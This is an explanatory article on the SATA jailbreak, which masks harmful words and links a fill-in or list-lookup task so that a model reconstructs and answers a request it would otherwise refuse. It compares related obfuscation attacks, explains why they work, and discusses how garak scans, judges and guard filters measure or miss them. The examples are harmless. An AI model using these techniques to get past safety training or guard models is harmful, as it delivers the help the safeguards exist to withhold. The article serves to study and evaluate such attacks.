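# SATA: a jailbreak that masks harmful words and has the model recover them

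## How SATA hides words and how the model recovers them

SATA, short for Simple Assistive Task Linkage, is a method for getting a large language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Dong and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and published it in *Findings of the ACL* in 2025. The method replaces the few harmful words in a request with blanks and adds a small side task from which the model can infer the missing words.

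Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, some of which describes how to do harm. In safety training, developers reward the model for helpful and harmless answers, using human ratings or a written set of principles, until it declines certain requests, which is called refusal. Many services add a guard model, a separate model that screens requests or answers for harmful content. These measures suppress what the model has learned but do not remove it, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju note in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026). A jailbreak is an input that draws out the suppressed material in an answer that the training or filters should have prevented. The opposite failure, refusing harmless requests, is called over-refusal, and it limits how strict developers can be.

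This description of SATA comes from people who rebuilt or re-ran the method, not from Dong and colleagues. The developers of garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, wrote their own version of one variant. *PUZZLED* (2025), a paper on jailbreaking with word puzzles, used SATA as one of its baselines. Both describe the same basic method, which masks the harmful words and then attaches a task that helps the model fill them in.

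### Masking, the assistive task and the link

SATA first masks the harmful words in a request. To use a harmless example, "How should I store bread?" becomes "How should I store ____?", which could be about wine, batteries or winter coats. This gives a filter little reason to block the request, but it also leaves the model with no way of knowing what the user wants.

It is not always obvious which words to mask, because a word that is innocent alone can reveal a harmful request in a particular sentence. Dong and colleagues used a language model to choose the words, while garak's developers used NLTK, a conventional text-processing library, because it is faster. In *Jailbroken* (2023), which predates SATA, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had GPT-4 flag the phrases that were sensitive in context, for an attack that cuts such phrases into fragments.

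The assistive task then puts the missing meaning back. SATA has two versions of it.

In the masked-language-model task (MLM), the model fills in a blanked-out word from its context. Language models are well suited to this because their basic training consists of predicting words from the words around them. Suppose the prompt includes the sentence "She kneaded the dough, let it rise and baked the ____ until the crust turned brown." The dough, the rising and the crust suggest "bread" and leave few other candidates, but "loaf" and "rolls" also fit. The difference hardly matters if the question is about storage. If the missing word is a technical term, however, a similar but wrong word could change the request, and the model would then fluently answer the wrong question.

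Element lookup by position (ELP) places the masked word in a list and gives its position. The prompt might contain "kettle, bread, window" and an instruction that the blank stands for the second item. The model can then find the exact word by counting, without guessing.

That precision makes the word easier to detect. A filter that scans for "bread" would catch it in the ELP example, where it appears in the list, but not in the MLM example, where it appears nowhere in the prompt. ELP instead hides the connection between the word and the question. A filter that only looks for forbidden words can ignore that connection, but a guard model that tries to judge the user's intent has to reconstruct it.

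The last step, linking, puts the masked question and the assistive task into one prompt, with an instruction to recover the word and use it. Each half is unremarkable on its own, since the baking sentence is a language exercise and the question about storage is incomplete. The model has already started working on the task by the time it combines them into the full request.

### Ciphers, ASCII art and word games

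SATA belongs to a family of jailbreaks that rely on obfuscation, rewriting a request so that its telling words are not where a reader or filter would expect them but its meaning can still be recovered. These jailbreaks all assume that the model can undo the disguise, but they differ in how they convey the hidden word and how much work it takes to recover it.

| Method | How "bread" travels | How the model gets it back |
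|---|---|---|
| SATA with MLM | As a gap in a sentence about baking | Infers it from context |
| SATA with ELP | As the second item in a list of three | Counts to the second item |
| Cipher | As "oernq", with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet | Reverses the rule, letter by letter |
| ASCII art | As large letters drawn with keyboard characters | Reads shapes spread over several lines |
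| Word game | As the answer to a clue, such as "a baker sells it by the loaf" | Solves the clue |

A cipher disguises every letter of the word by a fixed rule, so a model that knows the rule and applies it correctly recovers the word exactly. In 2023, models often failed to do this. Wei and colleagues sent several models 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. With ROT13, the thirteen-place cipher from the table, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude v1.3's were neither refusals nor on-topic answers, mostly a sign that the model was confused. GPT-4 did not have this problem with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as text, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was confused 91% of the time.

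Those models are long out of date, but cipher jailbreaks are still in use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers to disguise inputs and outputs. A cipher's fixed rule also helps the defender, who can reverse it before screening the text, and *DecipherGuard* (2025) builds a guard on that idea. An MLM blank has no rule to reverse, so the guard has to infer the hidden word, as the model it protects does.

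Another way to hide a word is to draw it in ASCII art. The best-known example is ArtPrompt, which Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of jailbreaks as masking sensitive terms with such drawings. ArtPrompt closely resembles SATA, since both leave most of the request in ordinary language and disguise only the sensitive words. But ArtPrompt requires the model to recognise letters from the arrangement of symbols across lines, which is an unusual task for a system that processes text as a sequence. Filling a gap in a sentence, as SATA requires, is much closer to what a language model normally does.

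Word games are even closer to MLM, since a clue and an MLM context both give facts about the word without giving its letters. The two differ mainly in difficulty and in how openly the task is presented as a puzzle. ELP is very different from a word game because the prompt contains the word itself and the model has almost nothing to decode.

Researchers disagree on how to classify these related jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) puts Base64 under linguistic encoding and ASCII art under embedded prompting, together with requests hidden in computer code. This grouping follows the surface form of the attack, so it is of limited help with SATA, whose MLM version looks like ordinary prose.

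Not every disguise works, either. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3,312 trials, with each technique aimed at one layer of defence. Techniques meant to slip past literal checks on the input scored 13% on a measure that weights each success by its severity, while those aimed at the output stage scored between 72% and 79%. Recent models thus handle tricks such as swapping a few letters in a forbidden word comparatively well. If SATA does better than that, the absence of a keyword cannot be the only reason.

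### Why a model might answer

The usual explanation is mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues set out in 2023. A model's initial training covers far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training, so the model learns abilities, such as reading Base64, in areas where it was never trained to refuse. It can then follow prompts written in such forms without having learned to decline them. Applied to SATA, the argument is that safety training consists largely of requests with no words hidden, so the model's tendency to refuse does not carry over to a question in pieces, even though the model can fill in the missing words and reassemble it.

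GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Base64 fits this account. It gave on-topic answers to only 3% of the encoded requests because it mostly could not read them. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more vulnerable, with on-topic answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close the gap, since safety training can fail to cover each new ability.

Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One test attack told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Following that instruction is harmless, but a refusal rarely comes after such an opening in ordinary text, so the model tends to answer the request. The attack worked on 22% of the requests with GPT-4. When the researchers changed the opening to a plain "Hello!", the figure fell to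 6%, which suggests that the wording of the opening mattered, not just the extra instruction.

This second account could also help explain SATA. On this view, masking the harmful word matters less than the task attached to it. Completing a sentence or looking up a list item is a legitimate task, and developers discourage models from refusing legitimate tasks. Once the model has begun, stopping halfway would go against both its training to follow instructions and its tendency to continue what it has started.

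The two explanations can both apply to the same attack, as they do in Base64 encoding, the standard example of mismatched generalisation. Encoding only the request got answers from GPT-4 in 9% of cases, and asking only for an encoded reply did so in 6%. Doing both got answers in 34%. An unfamiliar input alone cannot explain that jump. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the part of the reply already written influences whether the model refuses, which is also how the agreeable opening works. They had no access to the inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their evidence for both hypotheses as indirect.

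The most direct way to test whether SATA works because it hides the harmful word or because it gives the model an assistive task would be to restore the word and leave the task unchanged. If the model then refuses, the attack depended on hiding the word, as mismatched generalisation predicts. If it still answers, the task is the better explanation. It would also be useful to keep the word hidden and simplify the instructions until they put as little pressure on the model as possible.

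A model's internal signals offer another kind of evidence. *HARC* (2026) examined two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found one signal that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. The two signals diverge in Llama's late layers, and the same structure appeared across five model families. A model can therefore detect harm without refusing. If both signals stayed low on a SATA prompt, the model would seem to have missed the harm, which would point to mismatched generalisation. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would fit competing objectives better.

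Neither reading would be conclusive. Using the two signals this way is an inference from *HARC*, and a strong harm signal could also arise because the model recognises the harm but its habit of refusing doesn't extend to the unusual format, which would again be mismatched generalisation. The model may also recover the hidden word only while writing its answer, so a measurement taken on the prompt alone could come too early. *HARC* extends its measurements to the words of the response, and a study of SATA would need to do the same.

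A third candidate is attention dilution, described in Zhou, Sun and Meng's *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey that sorts 43 jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. A model spreads a limited amount of attention over everything in its input. The survey describes the dilution with two ratios. The first is the length of the rewritten prompt divided by the length of the original request, so a ten-word question inside a hundred-word prompt gives a ratio of ten. The second is the attention on distracting material divided by the attention left for the harmful part. As either ratio rises, the harmful part has less influence on what the model does.

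SATA is not among the 43, and the classifications of similar attacks don't show where it would fit. Zhou and colleagues attribute ArtPrompt to unfamiliar input, which is close to mismatched generalisation. They put Puzzler, a guessing-game attack, under attention dilution alone, and CipherChat, a cipher attack, under both. MLM's paragraph of context could plausibly dilute attention as Puzzler does. ELP is harder to explain this way, because a list of three words adds very little to distract the model. If lists that short are enough for the attack to work, dilution is probably not the main cause.

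## What controlled comparisons show about success rates

Researchers usually rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model.

ASR = successful requests ÷ requests tested × 100%

An attack that works on 30 of 100 requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%. ASRs from different papers often aren't comparable. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, rebuilt twelve known attacks and tried a range of settings. Even with the most successful settings, they could not always reach the rates in the original papers.

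There is little independent evidence on SATA itself. *PUZZLED* re-ran both versions, masking a single word in each request, to compare them with its own attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, made more detailed comparisons. Neither paper tested SATA or repeats the success rates that Dong and colleagues reported for it, but both provide evidence about similar attacks and about how far to trust such figures.

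### Counting attempts

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so its replies vary and an attacker who fails can simply ask again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability of failing 36 times in a row is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. An attacker who makes 36 attempts will succeed at least once about 84% of the time, even though the attack itself hasn't improved.

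Papers calculate success rates differently. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by attempts. Luo and Han count a request as jailbroken if any attempt within a fixed budget succeeds, which can give a much higher figure for the same replies. Their budget for attacks that disguise the request is 36 queries, so an attack with three templates gets twelve tries per template, and one with nine gets four.

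The formula tends to overstate the effect of repetition because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Luo and Han sent GPT-4o 100 harmful requests in plain words, 36 times each. The average attempt succeeded 4.89% of the time, so the formula predicts that about 84% of requests would succeed at least once. Only eight did, and those must have worked on roughly 61% of attempts, while the other 92 never worked. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the same repetition raised the success rate from 32% to 94%, so its refusals depended much more on chance.

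The number of attempts can also change which of two attacks has the higher success rate. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, with an attack that has the model reword the request repeatedly. On Vicuna, the rewording attack succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses, while DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both were limited to five responses, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewording attack 16%. The second test also cut the rewording attack from five searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

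Anyone reporting a success rate for SATA would need to include the number of attempts. It would also matter whether the tester ran MLM and ELP separately or counted a request as jailbroken when either worked.

### The same attack on different models

Luo and Han tested 19 attacks on six models, using the same 100 requests and the same judge throughout. They switched off the models' extended reasoning and ran the attacks on undefended models first, then added guards that blocked most of the attacks. SATA was not among the 19. The four most similar attacks also disguise the request, and their results varied widely between models.

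| Attack | Disguise | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SequentialBreak | Places the request in a question bank or a game | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| CodeAttack | Turns the request into code to complete | 100% | 97% | 24% |
| FlipAttack | Reverses the order of letters or words | 81% | 80% | 0% |
| MultiJail | Translates the request into nine languages | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Sends the request as it stands | 26% | 8% | 6% |

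FlipAttack worked on most requests with GPT-4o and on none with Claude Sonnet 4. Disguising a request can evidently lower its chance of success, since FlipAttack did worse than plain requests on Claude and MultiJail did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o. Three of the eight open-weight models that Maple and colleagues tested also gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge may have failed to decode the replies. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

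CodeAttack is probably the attack in the table most similar to SATA, since it also makes the request part of a completion exercise. One pass through its three variants worked on 76.5% of requests with GPT-4o and 10.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, so the 36-query budget does not explain the gap. If SATA behaves similarly, its success rate on one model is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

Newer models are not uniformly safer. Luo and Han later tried SequentialBreak with 200 requests from another test set. It succeeded on 7.5% of them with GPT-5.4-mini and 99.5% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both are small models, however, and in pilot runs against the most advanced commercial models, the attacks had success rates close to zero.

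*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found a similar pattern in two frontier models. Attacks that apply a fixed transformation to the prompt almost never worked on either model, while attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded more often. SATA is a fixed transformation, because its basic procedure doesn't change with the model's replies. Its success rate on the strongest current models is therefore likely to be low, although this is an inference and not a measured result.

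Results for obfuscation as a whole are mixed. In the MLCommons benchmark, which used 264 requests and reported on eleven attacks, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share reached 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks that put the request in a structured wrapper. Encoding tricks were among the weakest, in a group of categories that scored between 12.0% and 14.9%. *Guarding the Guardrails* analysed a human red-teaming challenge in which encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any attack family, at 9.4%.

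*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) instead found obfuscation to be one of the most consistent threats. It had some success on all seven models, including four that gave no harmful answers to direct requests. The two findings are compatible, since an attack can work occasionally on every model without working often on any. The category is also broad, covering ciphers, unusual character sets and foreign languages.

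SATA changes the surface of the request, as an encoding does, but it also gives the model a legitimate task, which makes it more like a wrapper. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks which supply a frame or a structure succeed more often than those which only alter the wording. If so, SATA's assistive task would matter more than its blanks, as the competing-objectives explanation also implies. Maple and colleagues also suspect that encodings score low partly because weaker models can't decode them. A gap in an ordinary sentence is much easier to fill. Both points suggest that SATA could do better than a typical cipher, but the benchmark can't confirm this because its developers keep the attacks' identities secret to stop companies from training against them.

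### Judges that count a translation as a success

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the number of attempts does. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways.

The simplest scoring method was keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, using the scoring rules from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. It gives a refusal zero and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The final score is (s + c − 2) ÷ 8, and only scores above 0.5 count as successes, so an answer rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

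One of the eight attacks translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the replies back into English. Across the three models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, the highest rate of the eight. Under the Qwen3 judge, it succeeded in 4 (2.7%), the lowest rate.

The researchers then read Vicuna's final response to each of the 50 requests. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently because it took translation to be the task. Keyword matching counted these responses as successful jailbreaks because the model had not refused.

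The 2.7% figure is less certain than the count of 31 translations. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels for these responses, and the team did not repeat the whole experiment. The three judges also can't be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. The classifier scored the translation attack at 62.7% and DeepInception at 0%, while the Qwen3 judge scored DeepInception at 37.3%. Still, a translated request is not an answer under any reasonable definition, so the keyword figure is far too high whatever the true rate is.

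A fill-in task could inflate SATA's scores in the same way, though this is an inference from the translation result, since Nguyen and colleagues tested no such task. Given the baking sentence and the question about storage, a model might reply only that the missing word is "bread". Keyword matching would count that reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it ignores the question. With MLM, a wrong guess at the word could also inflate the score, because an answer to the wrong question contains no refusal either.

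The judge needs the original request to detect that the model recovered the wrong word. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak robustness by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines success by comparing the response with the original request rather than the disguised prompt. A judge that saw only "How should I store ____?" would count good advice about batteries as a success. The same concern applies to automated scans with garak, which uses a detector to score each response.

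Judges that assess the content of answers are better than rule-based judges, but they still make mistakes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* measured success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B with a rule-based judge. With a judge that assessed content, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, and the apparent difference in safety almost disappeared.

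*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on a set of 400 responses. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best, agreeing with people 92.3% of the time. The HarmBench judge, which Luo and Han used, agreed 88.3% of the time. When Luo and Han checked it on undefended models, deliberately including many doubtful cases, it agreed with their labels 82% of the time. The judge is reliable enough to take the gap between 80% and 0% for FlipAttack seriously, but not a difference of a few points.

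A judge can agree with human labels on most responses and still count many failures as successes. Mu also used 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, like those a half-finished fill-in task would produce. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of them, but more than a third of the responses it rated successful were failures according to those labels.

The MLCommons judge, which combines several models, made similar errors. On 859 responses with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark itself, because otherwise the overall unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9% instead of 18.65%. Even so, Maple and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as precise.

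Repeated attempts make these errors worse, because each new response gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose a judge marks 5% of failed responses as successes, independently each time. An attack that never works would then appear to succeed on 84% of requests after 36 attempts at each.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the plain requests 100 times. Neither keyword matching nor the Qwen3 judge had found any successes with a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, partly because it counted incoherent replies that contained related words. The rate was 50% by the Qwen3 judge, and one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, estimated about 42%. Repetition therefore drew out some harmful answers, but keyword matching gave a success rate more than twice the researcher's estimate.

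### How good the jailbroken answers are

Disguising a request may make a model's answer worse, even when the model recovers the hidden words and answers the right question. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured it for 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, on five Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

The Anthropic team applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. For every jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They expressed the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's normal accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 45% is a loss of 25%.

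Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from how well the models could decode the question. In a sample of transcripts, the larger Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded the question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly.

The loss of accuracy also varied by type of question. It averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five benchmarks, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mainly on recall. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more.

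These results limit how far the translation finding generalises. The three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested have seven or eight billion parameters, and a small model that struggles with Zulu may well lose track of the question. A stronger model is more likely to fill in a SATA blank and then deal with the question. Inflated scores are therefore probably a bigger problem in tests of weak models than of strong ones.

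Anthropic measured the loss of ability separately from the chance of getting past the safeguards, so its results don't mean that jailbreaks usually succeed on strong models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters that Anthropic currently uses. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is one that does. It puts an automatically discovered string of text in front of the question. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and it reduced the model's accuracy on the harmless benchmarks by less than 5%.

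SATA was not part of this study either, but it should only slightly reduce the quality of a capable model's answers, since it leaves most of the question in plain words. A wrong guess at the masked word would reduce it more, and a benchmark that gives the model the whole question, even in code, can't measure that effect.

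## What the garak probe tests

Anyone with access to a language model can try a version of SATA on it with garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), a free, open-source scanner maintained by NVIDIA and outside contributors. Its more than 190 probes test for jailbreaks, data leaks, invented facts and many other failures.

garak is designed like Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending messages and analysing the replies. A probe sends prompts to the target, and a detector scores the responses (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). The target can be a bare model or a finished application with guard models around it. A good score on an application therefore doesn't show whether the model refused the prompt or a filter blocked it first.

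### From request to score

The SATA probe is called sata.MLM. It is active by default, so it runs when a user scans a model without choosing probes.

A run starts with requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks and defences. The probe uses only a subset, and garak's developers lightly edited some entries, so its results are not directly comparable with results from the full collection.

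NLTK, the text-processing library, then picks the words to mask, two per request by default. The probe inserts the masked request into a fixed template that presents it as an encyclopedia-style fill-in task, then sends the prompt to the model. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt. The detector scores each response from 0 (no failure found) to 1 (failure found). The final line shows how many responses passed out of the total, so 840/840 means the detector found no failures.

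Users can change most of these settings. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Auditing a Local NIM in Docker* sets seven responses per prompt and a failure threshold of 0.5. Two scans with the same probe can therefore use different settings, and the final figure doesn't show which.

According to garak's documentation, the template is the one that Dong and colleagues used. Besides using NLTK in place of OpenAI's GPT models, the probe departs from their method in two respects:

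- The module has a probe for MLM but none for ELP, so a scan provides no evidence about the list version of the attack.
- The probe works only in English. garak can translate prompts before sending them, but its developers advise against this here because of NLTK and the particular marker that stands for a blank.

The fixed template also limits what a good score can show. Because the template is public, a developer could train a model to refuse it without making the model better at refusing the same trick in different words. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a set plan can make an audit brittle, and garak includes other probes that adapt to the model's replies.

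### Masking the wrong words

NLTK is likely to choose the words less reliably than a language model would, because it has much less grasp of context.

Suppose the request is "How should I store bread in summer?" and "bread" is the word to hide. If the software masks "store" and "summer" instead, the prompt becomes "How should I ____ bread in ____?" The model might fill in "bake" and "a small oven" and then answer that question instead of the original one.

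This kind of mistake can distort the result in either direction. The word that should have been masked is still visible, so a model may refuse a prompt it would have answered with the right word masked. The scan then makes the model look more resistant to SATA than it is. The model may instead fill the blanks with something harmless and give a harmless answer, which the default detector will count as a successful attack.

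Even if the probe chose words perfectly, masking two by default would still cause problems. If a request has only one telling word, the probe also masks a harmless one, which gives the model less context for its guess, while a request with three telling words still shows one of them. The user can change the setting, but no single number will suit every request. *PUZZLED* masked only one word, so its results and those of a default garak scan would not measure quite the same attack.

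### What the default detector counts

The default detector for sata.MLM is MitigationBypass, which counts a response as a hit if it contains none of the refusal phrases on its list. According to garak's documentation, the phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations.

The list is several years old and reflects how one company's chatbot used to decline requests. A newer model, or one from another developer, may refuse in words that are not on it. For example, a human reader would recognize "Let's talk about something safer" as a refusal, but the detector will count it as a hit if the list has no matching phrase. The same can happen when a filter blocks the prompt and the application returns a standard notice such as "This content is unavailable."

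In a hypothetical run of 100 responses, 60 contain no listed refusal phrase and so count as hits, but only 20 of those contain harmful help. The other 40 might divide as follows.

| What the response contains | Number | MitigationBypass | A perfect refusal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 20 | Hit | Hit |
| Only the missing word, or an answer to the wrong question | 25 | Hit | Hit |
| A refusal in unlisted wording | 15 | Hit | Pass |
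| A refusal with a listed phrase | 40 | Pass | Pass |
| **Total hits** | | **60** | **45** |

garak would report that 40 of 100 responses passed, a failure rate of 60%. The true rate of harmful answers is 20%, and two out of every three hits are false.

The detector can also miss real successes. If a model gives harmful help and then adds a warning that contains one of the listed phrases, the response passes. If five of the 20 harmful answers ended that way and the total number of hits was still 60, only 15 of those hits would be real.

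Repeated responses also make the figure harder to interpret. At five responses per prompt, the 100 responses come from 20 prompts. The 20 harmful answers could all come from four prompts that worked every time, or each of the 20 prompts could have worked once. garak counts responses, so its total is the same in both cases. Luo and Han count requests, which would give an ASR of 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

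A high hit rate on sata.MLM is therefore a reason to read the responses, but it is a poor estimate of how often SATA works and a weak basis for ranking models. Two models that give harmful help equally often can get very different scores if one refuses in ChatGPT's old phrases and the other words its refusals differently.

garak's developers acknowledge the general problem. Derczynski and colleagues describe recognising when a language model has failed as a "severely challenging open problem" and note that keyword detectors catch only known patterns.

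### A classifier for refusals

garak now also has a detector that doesn't depend on a list of phrases. ModernBERTRefusal uses ModernBERT, a compact language model suited to sorting text into categories, which the developers trained further on about 19,900 synthetic examples to tell refusals from other responses. It can read up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for most replies.

Such a classifier should recognise many refusals in unfamiliar wording. In the hypothetical run, a perfect one would remove the 15 unlisted refusals and reduce the hits from 60 to 45. The real detector will make some mistakes, particularly if a new model's refusals differ from the detector's synthetic examples.

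The remaining 45 hits would still be more than twice the number of harmful answers. The classifier only detects refusals, so replies that give only the missing word or answer the wrong question still count as hits. The documentation for sata.MLM still lists MitigationBypass as the primary detector, so a user who wants the classifier has to select it.

A judge that assesses the content of the answer, like the best one in Mu's comparison, would be a better choice. This second assessment is possible because garak's report file records every prompt and response, though the judge would also need the unmasked request. Judging only the apparent failures, which garak collects in a separate hit log, would be quicker but would miss any harmful answer that MitigationBypass had marked as a pass.

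### How to read a published scan

garak can convert the results of a run into a report for the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a non-profit archive of failures in AI systems. AVID's *Database* includes garak scans of six models from February and March 2026, but it has no published result for sata.MLM.

The scan of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model is missing one report number, about where sata.MLM would come alphabetically. Four of the other five scans have neither a gap there nor a SATA report, so the missing number is probably a coincidence.

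All six scans do include a related probe, DRA, which disguises harmful strings and has the model reconstruct them. AVID (2026) published the DRA result for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, in March. The table below shows it alongside AVID's entry for Kimi K2 and an AVID scan of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that used a different probe.

| Model and probe | Detector | Passed | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
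| Mistral Small, DRA | MitigationBypass | 7 of 60 | 53 (88.3%) |
| Mistral Small, DRA | Prefixes | 3 of 60 | 57 (95.0%) |
| Kimi K2, DRA | MitigationBypass | 3 of 60 | 57 (95.0%) |
| Kimi K2, DRA | Prefixes | 4 of 60 | 56 (93.3%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, DAN | DAN | 127 of 127 | 0 (0%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, DAN | MitigationBypass | 67 of 127 | 60 (47.2%) |

The entries are easy to misread because each one describes its figures as a count of failures, while the column heading is "Passed", which matches how garak prints its results. Mistral Small's 7 of 60 therefore means that 53 responses contained no listed refusal. Reading the seven as failures would make it seem that the model had resisted almost every attempt.

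The Prefixes rows are harder to interpret. garak's documentation says this detector records a hit when a response starts with a common refusal, the opposite of a hit under MitigationBypass. If that is right, 57 of Mistral Small's 60 responses began with a refusal. But MitigationBypass found no refusal phrase in 53 of the same 60, so at least 50 responses would have had to open with a refusal that contained none of the phrases on its list. The documentation is much more likely to have the definition backwards, in which case only three responses opened with a refusal. Until the developers clarify this, the MitigationBypass rows are safer to use.

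Even those rows don't show that Mistral Small gave harmful help 88% of the time under DRA. The probe has the model rebuild a disguised string, and a response that did only that would count as a hit, much as the translated requests did under keyword matching in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. AVID classes the scans as "Measurements", which are numerical results with supporting data. None of them is in its separate "Detection" class, which is for measurements that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

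The number of hits in the gpt-oss-20b scan depended heavily on the detector. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a family of prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The DAN detector looks for signs that the model has adopted the role, such as the words "successfully jailbroken", and it found none in 127 responses. MitigationBypass counted 60 of the same responses as hits. The true number of harmful answers could be above zero, because a model can answer a harmful request without announcing that it is jailbroken, and well below 60, because a model can give a harmless reply without refusing.

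AVID's entries give only these totals. The people who ran the scan could answer the question by reading the 60 responses in garak's hit log and the 67 that passed.

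## How well defences handle hidden wording

A filter that searches for harmful words won't find any in an MLM prompt. Other defences examine the prompt's form, try to reconstruct its meaning, monitor the model's internal activity or check the answer. Researchers have tested all of these against attacks that encode, split or wrap a request. None of the six trials discussed below included SATA, so any conclusions about it are inferred from other attacks.

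### Filters that screen the prompt

Some filters ignore meaning and only check whether a prompt resembles normal text. They often use perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words it reads. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The strings of odd characters that some jailbreaks append to a request score far higher than ordinary prose.

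Luo and Han found that a perplexity filter cut the success rate of DSN, an attack that appends a string to the request, from 93% to 1% on Vicuna-7B and from 94% to 2% on GPT-3.5. The filter did nothing against SequentialBreak's question banks and games, or against ReNeLLM, which has a language model reword the request and build a scenario around it.

| Input filter | SequentialBreak (Vicuna / GPT-3.5) | ReNeLLM (Vicuna / GPT-3.5) |
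|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| Perplexity | 100% / 100% | 94% / 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 57% / 59% | 94% / 96% |
| WildGuard | 23% / 26% | 60% / 72% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% / 30% | 62% / 64% |
| The three guard models together | 6% / 7% | 16% / 26% |

Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, helped against SequentialBreak but not ReNeLLM. WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) helped against both attacks. Larger guards may be better at recognising disguised harmful requests, although differences in training could also explain the results.

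These figures come from a demanding test of the filters, because a request counts as a success if any of 36 attempts works (80 for ReNeLLM). When each of SequentialBreak's three templates got one try on Vicuna, only 6.8% of requests succeeded despite WildGuard, compared with 23% over all 36 attempts.

An MLM prompt is mostly fluent prose, so a perplexity filter would probably let it through. A large guard might do better, but ReNeLLM, which also produces fluent text, succeeded on at least 60% of requests against either large guard alone.

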